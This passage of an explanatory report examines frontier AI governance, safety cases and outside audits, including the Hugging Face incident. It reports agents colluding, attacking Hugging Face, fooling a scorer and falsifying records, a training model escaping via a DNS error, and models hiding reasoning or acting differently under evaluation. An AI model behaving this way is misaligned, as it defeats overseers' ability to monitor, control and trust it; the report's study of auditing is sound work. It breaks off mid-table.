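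A government intelligence agency could spend far more than €1 million. The company has to prepare for such an agency only if it expects to be a target, as any leading developer surely should. A model weaker than one anybody can download is exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Use inside the company

Rules that apply only once a model is released would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under the EU code, a company may develop or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. But the company doesn't have to complete the full assessment until it is ready to put the model on the market. Before then, it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses.

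OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU's rules and a similar California law. The framework covers models that the company has released, but it includes internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. This leaves a large gap, because staff often give a model more freedom than customers would. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can let models reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

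In November, OpenAI went further than its framework. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company also monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools.

### Incident reports

The EU code sets deadlines for companies to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious incident, and the clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

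| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also track near misses, but it has no separate deadline for reporting them. This is a weakness, because near misses may be the only warning of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

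In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a model's intent or attempt to misbehave should count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This definition would produce many more reports, but regislators would learn about a dangerous tendency before it did any damage.

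### Stopping and exceptions

If a model's risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, a company following the code must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary. It must then add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, because its report to the office is not due until the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the office accepts an interim version.

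OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a company's own stopping condition can work. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had also done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. A rule that no model may behave worse than the last would be fairly easy to check. But it would accept whatever faults the first model had, and the same rate of misbehaviour does more damage in a more capable model.

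A company can also change its thresholds as it reaches them. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some training and began to rewrite the framework. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the time, so the rewrite is not evidence that it was trying to escape its own rules. A shared standard would still need a procedure for changing thresholds, such as a notice period, to keep a company from loosening one just before it applies.

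OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee oversees their decisions. The EU code has no procedure for exceptions, but the person who decides which risks are acceptable can in effect grant one. To make this harder, the code suggests that the executive who monitors risk have no responsibility for research or products, and that a board committee supervise the whole process.

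In guidelines from September, OpenAI lists its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist as the people who approve a training run. Mowshowitz would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that people at more than one level of the company could veto a run. Neither arrangement requires approval from anyone outside the company.

### Building a safety case

A company could follow all these rules and still be unable to explain why its model is safe. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

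Suppose a developer wants to make a short case about one risk, that a model escapes onto the internet during training. It might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot reach the live internet during training |
| Evidence | The computers have no direct internet connection; the model runs in an isolated environment; other advanced models have tried to break out and failed |
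| Assumption | Engineers have found and closed every indirect route |
| Weak point | The tests cover only the routes that the testers, human or AI, thought of or happened to find |

OpenAI had a failure of this kind on 20 September 2026. IT之家 reports that a model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The assumption would have been wrong even if all the evidence of the kind shown in the table had been accurate at the time.

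The developer could strengthen the case with a monitoring system meant to stop any model that escapes. Suppose containment fails in 1 training run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 100 (both figures are invented). If the two failures are unrelated, an undetected escape happens in 1 run in 100,000. But a model clever enough to find a gap in the network may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of those escapes, an undetected escape happens in 1 run in 2,000, or 50 times as often.

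The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes that reviewers should look for in these arguments. Developers may treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignore results that don't fit, reason in a circle from assumptions nobody has checked, or underestimate attackers.

The work that the safety lab Apollo Research is doing at OpenAI shows how easily the first mistake could happen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo will assess:

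- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitors. If a model can hide its reasoning, a record with no detected misbehavior is weak evidence that it never attempted any.

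### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

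The guidelines described in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* included written dissents on how a training run might go wrong, a full list of remaining risks, and the means to pause a run or return to an earlier version. Developers would also keep unalterable records of what their agents did. But the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by staff or customers.

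By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these changes slowed its releases. It wrote that its advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, which leaves open when the group must. The company had not published a standard that outsiders could use to judge a safety case.

Mowshowitz thinks the September guidelines, if OpenAI followed them fully, would be far better than current practice but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on lists of risks. A list contains only the dangers somebody has thought of, and presumably nobody had listed the DNS error.

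### How safe, and how sure

A safety case still needs a standard of proof. The 2023 open letter's standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", sets a level of certainty but no limit on risk. The EU code allows only "acceptable" risk, but each company decides what is acceptable. The code also requires a safety margin to account for poor tests and failing safeguards, but does not specify its size.

A numerical ceiling on failures is much clearer. For example, a rule might require that a model fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. Tests can never completely rule out a higher rate, so the rule also has to specify how confident the testers must be. From those two numbers, testers can calculate how much testing they need to do.

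Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the testers need this chance to be at most 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the testers can rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

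| Highest allowed failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.9% confidence | Failures allowed per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 690,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 69 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 1 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes a little more than twice as many trials, whereas showing that the failure rate is below a ceiling ten times lower takes ten times as many. If one trial fails, the testers would need about 474,000 trials, instead of 300,000, to support a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

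At a billion uses a day, that ceiling would still allow 10,000 failures daily. Most people could live with that many rude answers, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent could be too many.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI:

- **The trials are independent.** If testers run 3,000 questions 100 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the question, they have learned about as much as from 3,000 trials. That supports a ceiling of only 1 in 1,000.
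- **Real use resembles the tests.** Attackers search for the rare requests that make a model fail, then share them and use them repeatedly.
- **The model stays the same.** An update, a new tool or more computing time can change the failure rate after the tests.
- **Testers recognise every failure.** They may miss a subtle security hole in a long piece of code. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test.

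Numerical ceilings suit failures that are common and easy to count, but they do not work for catastrophes, because nobody can release a model 300,000 times and count how often it causes a pandemic. Testers have to measure something else, such as whether the model can answer difficult laboratory questions, and then argue from that to the real risk. For catastrophes, a safety case with thresholds fixed in advance is probably the best available standard, even though people will disagree about how convincing it is.

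### Which harms belong in the standard

Amodei's June proposal covered only four risks. The EU code also requires every company it covers to assess four, but they are slightly different: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI disagrees about manipulation and handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules on how customers may use its products. Under the framework, it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

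Under the EU code, companies should also consider discrimination, privacy, the environment, democracy and the concentration of power. This list may add little in practice, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models. Much weaker software can also discriminate against job applicants, so a company could reasonably leave discrimination out.

The code's examples include certain weapons and cyberattacks but no other military uses. Such uses are already a practical problem. CBS News reports that Anthropic stopped a group linked to Iran from using Claude to help target US naval forces. In the same June essay, Amodei treats fully autonomous weapons as a threat to civil liberties and wants separate rules that would make them subject to laws and court orders.

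Supporters of a narrow standard can argue that companies and governments will agree on it more easily, and that a regulator should be able to block a model only over the gravest dangers. Many countries also have separate laws on discrimination and privacy. But a company could fully meet a narrow standard while its products harmed people every day. Those harms are also better documented than a catastrophe that may never happen, so a standard that ignored them would offer little to people who doubt it will.

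Politicians don't always separate threats to human survival from harms to users. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He cited the danger to human survival, but also demanded that OpenAI stop selling ChatGPT to children and stop it from encouraging engagement. Mowshowitz objects that Uthmeier was conflating quite different problems.

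Discrimination, environmental impact and military use call for different rules. Discrimination is well suited to statistical testing, since a tester can submit the same job application thousands of times under different names and compare the results. Environmental impact depends on how much energy and water a company's data centres use in total, which no test of a single model can measure. Military use depends mainly on the customer, which may be the government that enforces the standard.

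A narrow standard therefore seems better for deciding whether a company may train or release a model, with other laws covering the rest. But any certificate should state which risks it covers. Otherwise a hospital or an employer could mistake a certificate about biological weapons for proof that the model treats patients or job applicants fairly.

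## What an outside audit can and cannot find out

A certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could rigorously audit the leading AI companies. Its 48 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 open letter, and Dean Ball, who objected to the 2025 call for a prohibition. Several work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI companies' models, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

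An audit might support the conclusion that a company follows its own rules, that those rules are good enough, or that its AI system is safe. People easily confuse these conclusions. A company can follow weak rules perfectly and still release a dangerous system.

### From claim to finding

An audit usually begins with a written claim. In 2025, for example, Anthropic claimed that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR drafts of its argument, including one without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

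The auditor then examines the evidence. METR considers, among other things, whether a company has given enough information to support each major claim. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to point out every conclusion that depends on evidence the public cannot see.

An outside audit may find against the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report had not adequately supported its case about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR was criticising Anthropic's argument, and the models may still have been as safe as Anthropic believed.

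The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work. They can rerun its tests, study how it designed them, or follow its reasoning from the results to the conclusion. In robustness assessments, they use their own methods, such as new tests or attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, which is closer to consulting than to auditing, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, for instance on classified subjects.

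Each method misses some problems. An expert who reads the design of a biological weapons test may notice that it measures general knowledge of microbiology, but will not see a bug that appears only when the test runs. Rerunning the test might reveal the bug, but the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and models don't always give the same answer twice. Rerunning a badly designed test also produces another meaningless score. Outsiders who use their own methods have the best chance of finding a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

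### What each kind of access adds

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessors have only public information and public products to work with. An assessor can use these to show that a product behaves badly, but showing that it is safe is much harder, because the assessor rarely knows exactly how the company ran its tests or whether it withheld bad results.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What may remain unknown |
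|---|---|---|
| Public products | How a released model responds | How the company tested it, and what its unreleased models can do |
| Model internals | How the model reasons, and what it can do without safeguards | Why training produced this behaviour |
| Training records | What the model learned from and which behaviour training rewarded | How staff interpreted warning signs |
| Staff and documents | Who made each decision, and what they knew | Anything that staff leave out or have failed to notice |

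Auditors can learn more about a model if they can read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The reasoning also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the evaluation, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though a checklist helps only if the company answers it honestly.

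In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. These companies have therefore given outsiders some access beyond their public products.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Few organisations have an audit team with an expert for every role on the development team, which he also thinks is necessary because nobody can audit work they do not understand.

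### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence people should have in an audit's results.

| Level | What it requires | What doubt it reduces | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Whether a particular system has the properties the company claims | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
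| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a review of risks across the company | Whether a problem elsewhere in the company undermines the results | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a review of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Whether the auditors overlooked an important part of the company | Not yet feasible |
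| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Whether the company misled the auditors about something important | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at AAL-1 might confirm that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. At AAL-2, the auditor would also ask who inside the company can use a version that does not refuse, and how well the company protects that version from theft. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole organisations for this reason.

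An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. This limits what audits could do for an agreement to slow down, because the companies most worth checking would be those with a reason to cheat.

By late 2026, METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic had gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects. Its staff worked inside both companies, interviewed researchers and saw data on unreleased models. But each investigation covered a narrow set of questions, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broad review of the company's risks. METR also had to take some things on trust, such as OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the records it handed over.

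An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically if those conditions change. They also suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with continuous automated checks on its systems.

### Finding a flaw on purpose

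Auditors' skill is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws. Researchers can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a model. They trained the model to pursue high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, even when this meant exploiting the graders' mistakes. The model did not reveal this aim when asked. Four teams then investigated it without being told what the objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment is weak evidence about how much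 access mattered, but it is consistent with the case for giving auditors more access than a product's users have.

Later in 2025, Anthropic tried the same exercise with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

A larger set of tests, *AuditBench*, followed in 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and gave AI agents different tools for finding it. The agents did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agents much. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. An auditor's score on one set of planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide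 to performance on another.

A clean audit is stronger evidence that a model has no serious flaw when auditors are more likely to detect one. Suppose a model has a chance p of having a serious hidden flaw before the audit (for example 20%, an invented figure), auditors have a chance d of detecting the flaw if it exists, and they never report a flaw that isn't there. The chance that the model has a flaw despite a clean audit is then p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

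| Chance of detecting an existing flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 13% | 17.9% |
| 42% | 12.7% |
| 75% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

An auditor who finds 13% of flaws hardly reduces the doubt about whether a model that passes has one. Even at 75%, the rate among Anthropic's four human teams, about one in 17 models that passed would still have a flaw. Four teams and one model are far too few to establish a general detection rate. The teams knew it was an exercise, so they had good reason to keep looking, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

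### Models that notice who is asking

Auditors also need a model to behave in a test as it would in ordinary use. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models given the same tasks behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

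AI company employees run many safety tests, so a model that answers them more cautiously than other users could look safer than it is. However, recognising a user is not quite the same as recognising a test, and a slightly more cautious answer does not prove that the model is trying to deceive.

Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is "no longer visible" in newer models and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning may therefore find no sign of recognition even when it affects the answer. More testing would not necessarily help, because a model that behaved well only in tests could pass 300,000 of them without a failure.

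Chiodo recommends observing models when they do not detect that they are being watched. Steinhardt is less convinced by random checks of real conversations, because these checks do not let people anticipate problems. Auditors probably need both tests, which can reveal a danger before release, and records of real use, which can show whether the tests were realistic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

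In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Some agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unrelated to their assigned tasks but thought it would help the group. They were also mistaken about the scorer, because OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get past.

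Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They investigated the seven questions in the agreed scope, including how the agents had worked together and whether the agents had hidden their actions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how much damage the agents had done, or how training had produced the behaviour.

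The investigation also shows why auditors should check whether the evidence is complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who saw only the first set could have described those agents accurately but misjudged the incident as a whole.

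Before METR published its findings on 26 August, people believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face could study the intrusion on its own servers but had no access to the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also published on 26 August, says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

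OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out subtler changes. A company can therefore unknowingly give an auditor false evidence if its AI systems have altered the records.

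METR also had far too much material to read, with single records running to as many as millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made several mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of data. They also tended to accept the attackers' point of view, and one described a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

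METR would have needed far more time to do this work without AI. But if auditors rely on the same kind of model they are investigating, they may miss the same problems it misses. Using a model from another company, or more human checking, would reduce this risk. METR also could not run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

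METR's other investigation examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and saw data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models.

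METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

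Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures can be right, because AI does not speed up every part of research. If half of a project is work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half is waiting for experiments to run, the project would take 1/24 + 1/2 of the original time, or about 54%, so research would move only 1.85 times as fast. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. An auditor who had relied on interviews alone could have been badly misled.

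Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only public models could still argue that capability had jumped once but the pace had not otherwise changed. The scores of the newer internal models made that argument untenable.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement may have been literally true, but 1.97 is so close to 2 that "not yet" gave readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that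 the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic redacted far more than OpenAI had. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of progress in training methods and details of what might slow research down.

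Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is serious, because a report that helped every developer speed up would increase the danger. But outsiders can examine only the benchmark scores and must trust METR about the rest. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the secrets.

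### Compliance, adequate rules and safety

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the early warning threshold in its own policy. A company can thus misjudge where it stands under its own rules while its models are still fairly safe.

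Whether a company follows its rules is usually the easiest of these questions to answer, if the rules are precise. An auditor could tell whether a company had waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but only if the company handed over the right records. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have been important evidence of whether a slowdown was leaving more time for safety.

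An auditor needs a standard that the company did not write in order to judge whether the company's rules are good enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's practices with regulations and the best practice in the industry, as well as with its own policies. This works well for information security, where other industries have long experience, but less well for the control of advanced AI, where even the best company's practice may be inadequate. In that case, an auditor could report only that a company was doing as well as its rivals.

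An auditor can judge a system safe, but only for a stated version, use and set of risks. The judgment is most convincing when the model plainly lacks a dangerous ability, because the auditor doesn't have to know how the model would use it. If the model has the ability, the auditor must rely on its safeguards and its behaviour in tests, which the model may recognise as tests. As supporters of a halt argue, no current method could establish whether a system far more capable than its auditors is safe.

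Even a sound judgment about today's models may soon be out of date. When METR published its conclusion in early November about the models of 15 July, Anthropic had already finished training at least two newer ones.

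## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they check

METR criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but it could do so only because both companies had let it in, and either could have chosen someone else. A company can influence its auditor in five ways:

- It can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, or approve the individual members of the team.
- It can pay the auditor.
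- It can limit which systems, records and employees the auditor sees.
- It can delay the auditor's report or edit it.
- It can offer future work, such as another contract, another invitation or a job.

The prospect of future work can give auditors a reason to be gentle, even if nobody mentions it and they are unpaid. Redwood Research states that METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They worried that a report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, which affected what they wrote and removed. They stood by their findings and, to their credit, disclosed all this.

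### Control over publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. Anything they learned from using an unreleased model was OpenAI's confidential information, so they could not reveal a danger they found in it without permission. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had let METR, Apollo Research and others publish theirs.

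Both companies promised more in September 2026, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators a few days after Amodei's essay. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. The parties also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

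Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. This partly confirms the story. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

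Readers can still learn a lot from a redacted report if they know what kind of material is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, opens with a statement that, apart from the cases noted in the report, none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions. In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

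### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as employees.

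METR was the first evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

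These terms greatly reduce Anthropic's influence over access and publication, and METR takes no money from AI companies. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and decides which of them get more access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader access and publication rights after the review. While writing the review, SecureBio cannot know whether harsh criticism would hurt its chances.

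Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

It is also unclear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. The only material UA.News lists as open to removal at Anthropic's request is customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Yet METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, which appeared three weeks later, was heavily redacted. That investigation began in August, so older terms may have applied to it.

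### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's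 email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the same memo, the leader strongly endorsed the three researchers' recommendations, including one to keep working with outside auditors.

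OpenAI has not published evidence for its account, though it may have legal reasons not to. The researchers know what their managers told them but cannot prove the managers' motives. METR declined to comment.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". Employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say too little, and an auditor may then miss whatever the documents leave out.

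### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Mowshowitz gives many of the terms:

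| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
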